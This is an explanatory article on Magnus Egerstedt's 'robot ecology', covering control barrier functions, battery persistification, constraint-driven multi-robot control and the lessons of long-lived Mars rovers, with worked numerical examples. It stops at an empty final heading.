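# Magnus Egerstedt's "Robot Ecology": designing long-lived robots around constraints

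## From sloths to barrier functions, 2014 to 2018

Robot ecology is an approach to designing robots that stay outdoors for months at a time with nobody nearby to repair or recharge them. The control theorist Magnus Egerstedt developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in the second half of the 2010s and described it at length in a 2021 book, *Robot Ecology*. His main claim is that an engineer should first make sure the robot never gets into a condition from which it cannot recover, such as a flat battery in deep shade, and only then ask how well it can do its job. The name comes from the study of organisms in their habitats, and Egerstedt's first examples were slow tree-dwelling animals. He used mathematics from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines by feedback.

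Roboticists use the term long-duration autonomy for deployments that outlast a single battery charge and in which the robot recharges itself. Typical jobs are monitoring a crop for a whole growing season or recording the climate under a forest canopy.

Egerstedt studies how to control large teams of robots. He holds a doctorate in applied mathematics from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and a bachelor's degree in philosophy. After Georgia Tech, he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Irvine, in 2021, and he took office as provost of UNC-Chapel Hill on March 2, 2026, according to the latter's *Magnus Egerstedt named executive vice chancellor and provost*.

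### The sloths

The idea goes back to a family trip to Costa Rica in the mid-2010s. Georgia Tech recounts that Egerstedt was at a vineyard there when he saw two-toed sloths creeping along overhead wires, looking for food. He could not see how such slow animals survived among jaguars and eagles, so he began to read about them. In *From Sloths to the Soul of UCI*, he explains that nearly all tree-dwelling leaf eaters use little energy because this lets them be big enough to break down tough leaves but small enough to live among the treetops. A sloth can live on the calories of one small potato a day and may rest for 22 hours a day. Egerstedt said on the UCI Podcast that slowness also protects sloths, because birds of prey detect motion and have trouble seeing an animal that barely moves.

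In 2016 Egerstedt wrote to Jonathan Pauli, an ecologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who went on to advise the Georgia Tech team. Egerstedt had by then spent about twenty years trying to make robots faster and more agile, and farming gave him a reason to build a slow one. He had worked with autonomous tractors in the corn fields of Illinois, and a robot that stays in a field from planting to harvest has little need to move faster than the plants grow. He kept saying that such machines "lived" somewhere or "survived", words that, he told the podcast, "smelled more like ecology than robotics".

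To turn these ideas into motor commands, Egerstedt needed to write "the robot must survive" as a condition that a computer can check many times a second. His laboratory already had a tool for this, the control barrier function, when he wrote to Pauli. Aaron Ames had introduced it in 2014 with Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada. Ames moved from Texas A&M to Georgia Tech in July 2015, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's biography *Aaron Ames*. He brought the tool with him.

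### Control barrier functions

A robot's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, speed and battery level. Write the state as x and its rate of change as x'. Many machines fit the control-affine model

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the control input, the command that the engineer gets to choose. Picture a boat on a river. The term f(x) is the current, which moves the boat whether or not the engine runs, and g(x)u is the push from the propeller. "Affine" means that the input enters only in this simple way, multiplied by something and added on, never squared or buried inside another function. That restriction pays off later, because it keeps the safety condition linear in u.

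The engineer next picks a function h that is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state x where h(x) ≥ 0. The set is forward invariant if every motion that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Egerstedt co-wrote, defines safety as the forward invariance of this set.

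The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the basic condition for forward invariance in 1942. If h has a nonzero slope at the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point there (h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0). This is awkward for a control engineer because the condition applies only once the robot is already at the edge. An earlier kind of control barrier function, from 2007, in effect required h' ≥ 0 throughout the set. That is safe but far too strict, because a robot could never move closer to a wall, even from across the room.

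Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada found a condition between the two:

h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. Far from the boundary, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the boundary it can fall only slowly, and on the boundary it cannot fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state, some allowed input satisfies this inequality. A controller keeps the robot in the safe set if it always picks such an input and its output does not jump as the state changes. In the simplest case, α(h) = h, this works because h can shrink no faster than a decaying exponential, which never reaches zero.

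Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the robot inside it, then h passes the CBF test. So the test is no stricter than necessary for such sets.

What remains is to choose among the permitted inputs. In most applications somebody has already written a nominal controller, which does the task and ignores the danger. The computer therefore looks for the input closest to the nominal one that still meets the condition:

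minimize (u − u_nominal)², subject to h' ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Computers solve small ones very fast. In one test that the survey describes, engineers rebuilt a Segway and ran such a filter on a small onboard computer, averaging 0.4 milliseconds per solution. When kicked, the Segway stayed upright with the filter on and fell over with it off.

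A robot on a straight track shows the whole procedure. Its state is its position x and its input is its speed, so x' = u. A wall stands at x = 10. Take h = 10 − x, the distance left, and α(h) = h. As the robot advances at speed u the distance shrinks at the same rate, so h' = −u. The CBF condition becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), or

u ≤ 10 − x

Suppose the nominal controller always asks for a speed of 2.

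| Position x | Distance left h | Speed limit 10 − x | Speed applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Up to x = 8 the filter changes nothing. After that, the robot's speed equals its remaining distance to the wall, so the distance shrinks from 2 to about 0.74 after one second and about 0.013 after five, and the robot never touches the wall. The last row covers a robot that an outside force has pushed past the line. The limit there is negative, so the robot must back up. Real robots need this correction because noise and modeling errors can push them out of a set that they would never leave in theory.

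The choice of α determines when and how hard the robot brakes. With α(h) = 2h, the limit becomes 2(10 − x), so the robot keeps its full speed until x = 9 and then brakes harder. Both versions are safe in theory, but the second leaves less room for error.

The example is also easier than most real problems because the robot can change its speed instantly. For anything with appreciable mass, the input is acceleration, and h = 10 − x no longer works. The rate at which the distance shrinks then depends on the current speed, and the input doesn't appear in the condition. The engineer has to build braking distance into h, as Egerstedt's group had to do for its first application.

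### Robots in a crowd

To prevent collisions, roboticists had long added an avoidance routine that overrode a robot's task whenever another robot came too close. This works with a few robots but fails with many. In a Georgia Tech release that R&D World ran as *Team of Robots Learns to Work Together, Without Colliding* (2016), Egerstedt described how the avoidance routines take over everywhere at once and "the robots freeze", since any movement would bring one too close to another.

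Barrier functions offered a gentler kind of override. In October 2015, three months after Ames arrived, *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presented such a safety layer for robot swarms. Its second author, Li Wang, was Egerstedt's student and continued the work. In that first version, all the robots shared responsibility for avoiding collisions equally. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) extended it to teams in which some robots brake and turn better than others.

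For each pair of robots, their h compares the gap between them with the distance they would need to stop approaching each other if both braked as hard as they could. That stopping distance is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the sum of their maximum accelerations. The experiment used one Magellan Pro, 41 centimeters across, with a maximum acceleration of 0.5 meters per second squared, and three Khepera III robots, each 13 centimeters across, with a maximum of 2.0. If a Khepera and the Magellan approached each other at 1 meter per second, they would need 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2 meters to stop closing, plus the minimum separation the engineer had set. The pair is in its safe set as long as the gap is at least that large.

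Each pair contributes one linear constraint, so four robots give six constraints and ten give 45. A single quadratic program can find, for the whole team, the accelerations closest to the ones the robots had planned. Solving it on a central computer gets harder as the team grows, so Wang and colleagues also split each constraint between the two robots in proportion to their maximum accelerations. Between a Khepera and the Magellan, the Khepera does four fifths of the avoiding. A robot that hasn't been given its neighbor's limits can start from a pessimistic guess and raise that guess as it observes the neighbor's motion, and the proof of safety still holds.

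In the laboratory, the four robots had to swap places across the diagonals of a rectangle, using a nominal controller that drove each one straight toward its goal. The Magellan kept moving forward through the middle. The smaller robots turned aside and waited for it to slow down near its destination before continuing, and all four reached their goals.

The guarantee covers only collisions, as the paper openly states. Robots with conflicting goals sometimes ended in deadlock, safe but not moving toward their goals, so the old freezing problem had become rarer but had not disappeared. In dense crowds the constraints could also contradict one another, leaving the quadratic program without a solution. The second failure is more worrying for a robot that must look after itself for months, because the proof assumes that a permitted input always exists.

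Even so, the filter suited Egerstedt's later purpose very well because it works without any information about the task. His group relied on this at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where people anywhere can run their own code on real robots. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes how barrier certificates screen users' commands so that a faulty program does not wreck the equipment. Wang was meanwhile moving toward handling several requirements at once. The paper behind the 2016 press release, *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016), combined avoiding collisions with keeping the team connected.

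### The 2018 paper

Egerstedt had publicly combined the two lines of work by February 8, 2017, when he gave the lecture *Persistent Environmental Monitoring: Robots That Seemingly Do Nothing Most of the Time* (Egerstedt, 2017). The lecture covered barrier certificates and included what he called a detour into ecology, by way of the three-toed sloth. *Robot ecology* (2018), a seven-page article in *Annual Reviews in Control*, was the first full statement of the idea. Egerstedt wrote it with Pauli, the roboticist Seth Hutchinson and Gennaro Notomista, then a doctoral student in Egerstedt's group.

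The four start from the ecologist's premise that an organism and its environment are tightly coupled. A robot that stays out for months is in a similar position, because conditions change around it and its tasks take longer than one battery charge allows. They propose to write what the robot needs to keep going as "survival constraints", each with its own barrier function, and to combine these using Boolean composition (the logical operators "and" and "or").

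If the track has a second wall at x = 0, the robot must keep clear of both walls. The functions are then 10 − x and x, and the smaller of the two is positive only when both are. The minimum therefore expresses "and", while the maximum expresses "or", which is useful when, say, a robot has to stay within radio range of at least one of two stations. Halfway between the walls, the minimum switches from one function to the other and has no single slope, so the theory needs a generalized derivative to cover such points.

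*Robot ecology* applied the construction to environmental monitoring with a team of mobile robots. A year later, Ames and colleagues wrote out a controller of this type in which the collision and energy constraints are strict. The monitoring task enters the same quadratic program as a constraint with slack, so the robots may fall short on it, at a penalty, whenever survival requires.

Energy is the constraint that matters most for a robot on its own, and *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) treats it separately. No one had yet shown that the method keeps a robot running in the wild. The demonstration in the 2019 survey used six robots indoors at the Robotarium, with simulated batteries and charging stations projected onto the floor. When Georgia Tech announced SlothBot, a slow solar-powered robot that travels along a cable, the longer studies in the tree canopy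 of the Atlanta Botanical Garden were still a plan.

Ecology's role was also less settled than the title suggests. Egerstedt took from the animals a view about which constraints should be strict, but the mathematics doesn't depend on sloths, and the group was already using barrier functions before he wrote to Pauli. The engineer still had to turn a particular habitat, with its shade, weather and wildlife, into a particular function h.

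## Persistification: keeping the battery from running out, 2018 to 2021

A robot on a months-long job will eventually run out of power even with a larger battery. Egerstedt's group addressed this with persistification, which means changing a task's control inputs as little as possible so that the battery never runs out.

In the simplest older method, the robot turns back when its charge falls to a fixed threshold, say 30%. This ignores distance, so a robot near its charger turns back too early and one far away may turn back too late. *Control Barrier Functions For Energy Sufficiency In Mobile Robot Systems* (Fouad, 2023) describes refinements that adjust the threshold to the distance home or weigh the risk of running out against the value of carrying on, but none of them came with a proof that the robot would get back.

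Other groups worked on the schedule or on the makeup of the team. Mitchell and colleagues (2015) planned the robots' routes like delivery routes, with detours through refueling stations. Derenick, Michael and Kumar (2011) kept standby robots that could fill in while others were docked. Kamra and Ayanian (2015) divided the team into task robots and delivery robots that brought them energy. In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks using Control Barrier Functions* (2018), Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt objected that such methods suited only particular robots and environments. They wanted a layer that an engineer could add to any task.

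The engineer adds the battery level E to the robot's state, then writes a function h that is zero or more only while the robot has enough energy to get home. The same kind of quadratic program that prevents collisions then corrects the nominal input.

### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. A robot uses 1% of its charge per second whether it moves or not. Its top speed is 0.5 meters per second, and its charge must never fall below 10%. From d meters away it needs 2d seconds to get home, which costs 2d percent of its charge. The energy to spare is therefore

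h = E − 10 − 2d

If the robot moves away from the charger at speed v, then h' = −1 − 2v. With α(h) = 0.1h, the barrier condition becomes −1 − 2v ≥ −0.1h, or

v ≤ (0.1h − 1)/2

The table shows the result for a robot 10 meters from its charger.

| Charge E | Energy to spare h | Limit on outward speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 1.0 m/s | Full speed allowed |
| 45% | 15 | 0.25 m/s | Half speed at most |
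| 40% | 10 | 0 | No farther out |
| 30% | 0 | −0.5 m/s | Home at full speed |

In the last row the trip home takes 20 seconds and 20% of the charge, so the robot arrives with exactly 10%.

This caution reduces working time. A robot with perfect knowledge could work at full speed until h reached zero and then turn around, but this one starts to slow down at h = 20. As with the wall, a steeper α postpones the slowdown. With α(h) = 0.5h, the robot could run at full speed until h = 4.

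The guarantee also depends on 2d being an accurate estimate of the charge needed to get home. If a headwind halved the robot's speed, the trip would use 4d, and the robot in the last row would run out of charge on the way.

### One hour on real batteries

The 2018 paper used an h of this form, with a different formula for the trip home. Its robots slow down as they near the charger, moving at a speed of k times the remaining distance, so the energy they need to get there grows with the logarithm of the distance. Each robot has its own charging station and solves its own quadratic program. When a robot arrives with a low battery, a separate docking routine takes over until the battery is charged. If it crosses its station with plenty of charge, it keeps working.

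The proof that a permitted input always exists assumes that the robots have no speed limit. At h = 0, the condition requires a robot to drive toward the charger at a speed of k times its distance from it. An engineer therefore has to choose k small enough that a real robot can reach this speed from the farthest point in its territory.

Notomista and colleagues tested the method at the Robotarium on a coverage task, in which each robot covers the points closest to it and moves toward the center of that region. Six robots worked for an hour in a 130-by-90-centimeter arena, and each recharged at least once for 10 minutes. Unlike the robots in the 2019 survey's demonstration, these ran on real batteries. The batteries did not discharge quite as linearly as the model assumed, but the group had set the model's discharge rate to the fastest it had measured over several cycles. The voltage traces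 show that every robot reached its charger before its battery fell to the minimum voltage.

The drawback appeared in the coverage cost, which adds up the squared distances between the points in the arena and the robots responsible for them. It was lowest when most robots were working and rose whenever some were charging. The paper suggests standby robots as a remedy, so the older idea could still be useful alongside the new one.

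### Energy as a field

A solar-powered robot has no single station to return to. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore described the energy supply in their 2019 paper as a field I(x,t), a number between 0 and 1 for every position x and time t. It can stand for sunlight that moves over the day. A charging station is then just a narrow bump in the field. The battery follows the law

E' = k(w − E), where w = 1 / (1 + ((1 − E)/E) · e^(−λ(I − I_c)))

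Here E runs from 0 to 1, k sets how fast the battery responds, and λ sets how strongly the supply affects it. When I equals the constant I_c, the exponential equals 1, so w equals E and the charge holds steady. The battery charges in brighter places, where w is larger than E, and drains in darker ones.

Notomista and Egerstedt used λ = 3 and I_c = 0.85 in their simulation. With a half-full battery, w is about 0.61 in full light and 0.07 in darkness, so E' is about 0.11k in full light and −0.43k in darkness. At that charge level, the robot loses charge in darkness almost four times as fast as it gains charge in full light.

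They checked the law against 24 hours of light and battery measurements from a solar-powered robot, an early SlothBot. They compared the measured and predicted rates of change and concluded that the law reproduces the exponential charging and discharging of real batteries. One day of data from one robot supports the shape of the curve but doesn't establish how well the law would hold through a winter or with an aging battery.

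### When the input drops out

Notomista and Egerstedt deliberately left the robot's input u out of the battery law, although driving uses energy. They set the charging and draining rates to those of a robot whose motors are running at full power, so a real robot should always do at least as well as the model predicts. The margin between the two also absorbs some errors in the model. It may be very large for a robot like SlothBot, which spends much of its time standing still, and a larger margin means more time spent in the sun instead of at work. Cortes and Egerstedt revisited this assumption in *Task Persistification for Robots with Control-Dependent Energy Dynamics* (2022).

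The choice also creates a mathematical problem. To keep the charge between a minimum E_min and a maximum E_chg, the 2019 paper uses

h₁ = (E_chg − E)(E − E_min)

which is positive only between the two limits. Its rate of change depends on E', and E' depends on where the robot is but not on what it is doing. The barrier condition therefore contains no u, and the computer has nothing to adjust. The input appears only in the second derivative, because moving changes the light that the robot receives. Control theorists say that h₁ has relative degree 2, the number of times one must differentiate it before the input shows up. (The 2018 version avoided this because its h included the distance to the charger, which changes as soon as the robot moves.)

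The solution is a cascade of barrier functions. Define a second function

h₂ = h₁' + γ₁h₁

with a positive constant γ₁, and apply the barrier condition to h₂ instead. As long as h₂ stays at zero or above, h₁' ≥ −γ₁h₁, which is the original condition for h₁. Protecting the second function thus protects the first. Notomista and Egerstedt proved this for any relative degree, with one more function for each extra derivative.

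The same trick handles the robot with mass that the simple wall example could not. Its speed is v, its input u is its acceleration, and the wall is still at x = 10. Then h₁ = 10 − x and h₁' = −v, with no u in sight. Taking γ₁ = 1 gives h₂ = 10 − x − v, and the condition h₂' ≥ −h₂ works out as

u ≤ 10 − x − 2v

At a speed of 2, the robot may still accelerate at up to 1 when x = 5, but it must brake at 1 or more when x = 7 and at 2 or more when x = 8. The cascade's guarantee covers only robots that start with every function in the chain at zero or above. It does not apply to a robot that starts at x = 9 with a speed of 2, because h₂ = −1 there, even though the robot has not reached the wall.

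For the battery, the cascade makes the robot head for brighter ground as its charge approaches the minimum. The function h₁ doesn't measure how far away that ground is, so the engineer has to allow for the journey when choosing the constants. The formula multiplies the input by the slope of the energy field, so where the field is flat, as in the middle of a large shadow, the condition gives the robot no direction to go in.

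### Exploration and surveillance

With the barrier condition alone, a robot could leave its charger after gaining only a little energy and soon have to come back. Notomista and Egerstedt added a second requirement that pushes the charge toward E_chg. The robot can fall short of this requirement at a penalty, which is higher once charging has begun. It therefore tends to work until its battery is low and then charge fully.

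They tried this in simulation with one robot exploring a map. Most of the information lay in the center, while two patches of light slid back and forth along two sides. The robot followed a route computed in advance until its battery ran low, then left to find a patch of light. Its charge stayed within the limits throughout. The full-recharge rule reduced both the number of charging trips and the robot's total departure from its planned inputs. Even so, the time the robot spent in each area matched the amount of information there less closely than it did for an imaginary robot with unlimited energy.

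The surveillance test used seven real robots in the Robotarium's larger arena, 4.5 by 3.5 meters, with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured battery levels of all seven stayed between the limits. Coverage again improved when every robot was free to work.

In both tests the researchers knew the energy field exactly because they had designed it. The controller needs the value of I, its slope and how it changes with time. A robot under a forest canopy would need a map of the sunlight and some idea of where the shade will move. Neither experiment tested how a robot might get this information.

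### Finding the way home

Even with a charger in a known place, the trip home can be hard to price. The invented robot's 2d assumes a straight line, and the answer is wrong if there is a wall in the way. At Polytechnique Montréal, Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, dealt with this by letting the robot map its surroundings as it explores. A path planner uses the growing map to find a route back to the charger, and the barrier function compares the energy left with the cost of that route:

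h = energy left − (power at return speed / return speed) × length of route left

The controller keeps an imaginary point on the route and makes the robot stay close to it. While the robot has energy to spare, the point stays with it and the robot explores freely. When h approaches zero, the point starts moving toward the charger and the robot follows. The planner may propose a new route at any time before the return begins, but the controller accepts it only if the robot has enough energy for it. Otherwise the robot keeps its old route and adds the stretch it has just traveled.

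Return speed strongly affects how much energy the robot needs to get home, because in the simulations its sensors and computers drew 20 watts regardless of how fast it moved. Under the published power model, driving in a straight line uses about 88 joules per meter at 0.5 meters per second, but about 247 at 0.1. A 40-meter route home would take 3.5 kilojoules at the higher speed and 9.9 at the lower, out of a total energy budget of 12 kilojoules.

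Fouad and colleagues compared their barrier method with fixed charge thresholds for turning back in three simulated mazes, 30 meters on a side, with 50 runs for each case. At the higher return speed, robots using the barrier method covered 5% more area than those that turned back at 50% charge and 20% more than those that turned back at 60%. Neither threshold caused robots to exceed the budget. A 30% threshold covered more ground than the barrier method, but many of its runs exceeded the budget. At the lower speed, the barrier method covered a median of 204 square meters, against 268 for the 30% threshold, which exceeded the budget in most runs. The barrier method can therefore give robots more working time than a safe fixed threshold, because it lets them stay out longer when they are close to home.

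The group also ran the method on a real rover, which explored corridors on a budget of 7 kilojoules and had used almost exactly that much each time it returned. The group simulated the battery changes.

This removes the need for a map in advance, but the robot must still know where its charger is, and the method assumes that obstacles don't move. The method does not help a solar robot find sunlight in an unfamiliar forest. It also depends on the power model. If driving takes more power than expected, the imaginary point moves faster, and the robot speeds up to follow it and uses still more power. The speed settles if the error is small, but not if it exceeds a certain limit, and a fast return speed leaves less margin for error. Fouad writes that a more pessimistic model would help but would hinder the mission.

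### Sharing a charger

*Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) points out that the early persistification papers assumed that each robot had its own charger. Fouad and Beltrame dropped this assumption in work published in 2020 and 2022. They added barrier functions that space out the robots' arrivals at a shared station, and calculated how many robots one station can serve. That number falls if the robots drain faster or need longer gaps between arrivals, so a pessimistic estimate of the drain rate reduces the allowable team size. Every robot also has to exchange information with every other. In a three-robot example in Fouad's thesis, removing one communication link can leave two robots with the same arrival time.

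Some recent work manages energy without a barrier function. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) switches each robot between coverage, return and recharging modes, and rearranges the remaining robots when some leave to charge. Its battery model includes motor effort, but the paper assumes that the recharging zone has room for several robots at once.

Notomista, now at the University of Waterloo, has continued to use barrier functions. Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control...*, combined the battery constraint with obstacle avoidance and allowed for errors in the robots' positions and movements. Their controller enforces both constraints strictly but can relax the coverage task. In their battery model, energy use depends on a robot's actual speed, so standing still saves energy. In a test with four robots, two moved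 aside to let a third reach the charger, which temporarily worsened coverage. In 100 simulations with ten robots, no battery fell below the 10% minimum.

This controller plans a route to the charger as if the other robots were standing still. Niu and colleagues warn that several robots with low batteries near the same obstacle could together break the team's safety limit, even if each has a safe route. The test with four real robots lasted 87 seconds and used simulated batteries, so it checked the controller's speed and coordination more than its endurance.

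## The 2021 book: survival as a constraint

Egerstedt brought this work together in *Robot Ecology: Constraint-Based Design for Long-Duration Autonomy*, which Princeton University Press published in December 2021. The first part introduces long-duration autonomy and the ecology behind it. The second covers barrier functions, persistification and ways of combining constraints, and the third covers robots in the wild. He told the UCI Podcast that he wrote it almost as two books, with an opening a high-school student could follow and a technical half for graduate students.

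### Why optimal plans are fragile

Engineers usually define a robot's task as finding the inputs that minimize some quantity, such as distance or time. The resulting plans often go right up to a limit. The shortest path around a building touches its corner. In Egerstedt's example on the podcast, the quickest way to stop at a stop sign is to keep the accelerator down and brake at the last second, so a small mistake leaves the car in the middle of the intersection.

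Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at the speed limit of 20 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second. It needs 25 meters to stop, so the driver gets there soonest by starting to brake 25 meters from the sign. If the road turns out to be wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 6 meters per second every second, it passes the sign at 10 meters per second. A driver who starts 40 meters away and brakes less hard arrives three quarters of a second later and stops in time on either road.

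Notomista and Egerstedt (2018) argue more generally in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* that optimal controllers depend on a precise model, which will probably be wrong at some point during a deployment of several months. In the abstract of his talk *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy*, Egerstedt concludes that optimality "should take a backseat" to survivability.

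Barrier functions do not remove this fragility on their own. A filter with a steep α also brakes late, as the robot on the track showed. The engineer has to add the safety margin by choosing a gentler α or a pessimistic model, and can add one to an optimal plan too. Egerstedt's argument is strongest for robots that nobody can rescue. When a factory robot overshoots, someone loses a few minutes, but a solar robot that runs out of charge under a tree cannot continue its mission.

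### Survival and survivability

A robot survives as long as it keeps working, but survivability also requires it to stay out of every state from which it might be unable to recover. Egerstedt explained the difference on the podcast with the example of a car that has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. On the wet road above, a car moving at 20 meters per second needs 33.3 meters to stop. If the car is 30 meters from a wall and cannot steer around it, the driver can no longer prevent a crash.

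Ames and colleagues give a recipe for turning this idea into a barrier function. The engineer starts with a function ρ that is zero or more as long as nothing has gone wrong, then chooses a fallback maneuver, such as braking hard. The value of h in any state is the lowest value that ρ would ever reach if the robot began the maneuver at that moment. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, ρ is simply d, and

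h = d − v²/(2a)

At 30 meters on the wet road, ρ is 30 but h is −3.3, so the car is already outside the safe set, though still in an allowed state.

Under some smoothness conditions, an h built this way is a valid CBF, and the fallback maneuver is a permitted input everywhere in the safe set. With a single constraint, the quadratic program therefore always has a solution there. However, this approach can be too cautious. An h based on braking alone rules out states from which swerving would have saved the car.

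The recipe can also be hard to compute. The Segway's motors accepted at most 15 volts, so simple limits on its tilt were not enough. Engineers instead calculated its safe set on a grid with 75 points along each of three dimensions, or 421,875 points in total. The same grid in six dimensions would have about 178 billion points.

Persistification follows the same reasoning, with the drive to the charger as the fallback. The hypothetical robot from the energy example is 10 meters from its charger with 25% of its charge, well above its 10% minimum. But the drive back takes 20%, which would leave it with only 5%, so its h is −5 and it has already stayed out too long.

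### Costs against constraints

An engineer could instead keep minimizing a cost and include survival in it. Egerstedt considers a weighted sum in the book:

σ·C_task + (1 − σ)·C_charge

A hypothetical robot can either keep working and run out of power or turn back and leave its work unfinished. C_task is the penalty for neglecting the work, C_charge is the penalty for neglecting the battery, and σ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both penalties are invented.

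| Choice | C_task | C_charge | Total at σ = 0.5 | Total at σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Turn back | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |

The robot turns back at σ = 0.5 and strands itself at σ = 0.7. Its choice changes at σ = 0.625, where the two totals are equal. A survival constraint removes "press on" from the robot's options, so the weight no longer affects its choice.

Notomista and Egerstedt had made this objection in 2018 to methods that weigh the task against an energy reserve. Without careful tuning, robots using such methods will give up survivability for a short-term reward. In slides for a 2023 lecture, *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, Notomista noted that there is no single right way to combine objectives, which could be added or multiplied, whereas constraints can be combined only by enforcing them all.

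A defender of weighted costs can reply that the penalty was too small. If the penalty for running out of power is 1,000 instead of 10, the robot turns back at any σ below 0.994. An engineer who knows the maximum value any task could have can set the penalty above that once and never change it.

The difficulty returns when the costs change. Suppose a rare orchid flowers, raising the cost of turning back from 6 to 30. If the penalty stays at 10, the tipping point drops from 0.625 to 0.25, and a robot with σ = 0.5 that was previously safe now strands itself. The constraint needs no adjustment because it does not include the orchid's value.

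Constraints need tuning as well, because somebody has to choose the minimum charge, the assumed drain rate and α. But an engineer can at least measure a battery's drain rate, while no measurement can determine how much weight to give orchids relative to batteries.

Weighted costs still have advantages over strict constraints. No controller can reduce the risk of stranding to zero outdoors, but a weighted cost can penalize a one-in-a-hundred risk more than a one-in-a-million risk. A strict constraint also forbids sacrifices that the owner might want, such as a fire-monitoring robot spending its last charge on a warning.

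On the podcast, Egerstedt called energy management "almost the first order of business", ahead of reaching the right place to look for orchids. He also said he did not want a robot to become an invasive species, and a robot could survive and still fail that aim. The controller that Ames and colleagues describe treats energy and collision avoidance as strict constraints of equal rank. If another machine blocks the only way to the charger, the robot may be unable to satisfy both, and the formula does not specify which to give up. Notomista's slides list feasibility first among the questions about this kind of controller.

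### Doing as little as possible

Ecologists hold that the constraints of a habitat strongly shape how the animals in it behave. Notomista and Egerstedt asked in 2018 whether constraints alone could also control a team of robots. They replaced the nominal controller with an instruction to do nothing unless a constraint requires it:

minimize u², subject to the survival constraints and the task constraint

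A robot with only survival constraints would sit on its charger forever, so it also needs a task constraint to get it moving.

To build one, the engineer takes a cost J that is zero when the task is complete and positive otherwise, and sets h = −J. This h is negative until the work is done, so the robot starts outside its "safe set". The barrier condition then works as it did for the robot that had been pushed past the line on the track, and drives the state back toward the set. Here that means making progress on the task. A slack variable δ lets the robot fall short, at a penalty:

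minimize u² + κδ², subject to J' ≤ −α(J) + δ

This form assumes an α that treats positive and negative values symmetrically. The constant κ sets how much falling short matters, and the survival constraints have no slack.

Suppose a robot is 4 meters from a site it should visit and moves toward it at speed u. Let J be half the squared distance, which is 8, and let α(J) = J and κ = 1. Moving closer reduces J at a rate of 4u, so the task constraint becomes 4u ≥ 8 − δ. Standing still would require δ = 8, for a total penalty of 64. The best choice is a speed of 1.88 with δ = 0.47, for a total penalty of about 3.8. The table adds two invented limits from a battery constraint.

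| Battery constraint | Speed toward the site | Slack δ |
|---|---|---|
| Not active | 1.88 | 0.47 |
| No faster than 0.5 toward the site | 0.5 | 6 |
| At least 1 away from the site | −1 | 12 |

In the last row the robot retreats to charge, and the slack absorbs the whole conflict.

The formula still contains a weight, κ. With κ = 0.01, the unrestricted robot would move toward the site at only 0.28, close to the idling described in the objection. But in the last row the robot retreats at the same speed for any positive κ, so a badly chosen weight can slow this robot's work without making it run out of power.

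Notomista and Egerstedt proved that, without competing constraints, the method brings the robots to an arrangement where small movements no longer reduce J, though another arrangement may be better. They also showed that for some tasks each robot can compute its own input from the relative positions of its neighbors, with no central computer.

Their main experiment took place at the Robotarium. Six robots spread out to cover a rectangular area while two more served as moving obstacles. The laboratory limits the length of each experiment, so the researchers simulated batteries that drained fast enough for every robot to go through two charging cycles. No battery fell below the minimum, and the robots avoided the obstacles and ended in a stable arrangement. The experiment showed that the parts work together, but it did not include a comparison team that used a weighted cost, so it did not measure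 how much better constraints perform.

In *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), Notomista simulated six robots and had two break down partway through. The energy constraint held for every robot except one, which broke down away from its charging station and could not get back. A survival constraint covers only the dangers that the engineer has written into it, and this one did not cover breakdowns.

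### The Mars rovers

Egerstedt's best-known example of slow, long-lived robots is the pair of NASA rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, that landed on Mars in January 2004. NASA planned for 90 Martian days of work. Spirit lasted about 6 years and Opportunity about 15. In Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot* (2020), Egerstedt said that speed had mattered little for the rovers, which collected a great deal of information while moving slowly.

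The Mars rovers had help, as Egerstedt concedes in the book. NASA engineer Matt Keuneke told Wood, in *How NASA kept its Mars rovers alive long past their expiration dates*, that the designers expected dust to eventually cover the solar panels and cut off the power. Lucky winds blew some of it away. People on Earth also sent the rovers daily commands. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, 2007) describes how operators chose between planning a drive themselves and letting the rover find its own way.

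The rovers therefore support Egerstedt's view of priorities. Their team could not repair them, so it ran them slowly and carefully, and they kept producing science for years. They provide little evidence about whether a robot can look after itself, and none about the kind of barrier function Egerstedt uses, which Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced ten years after the landing.

### SlothBot in the garden

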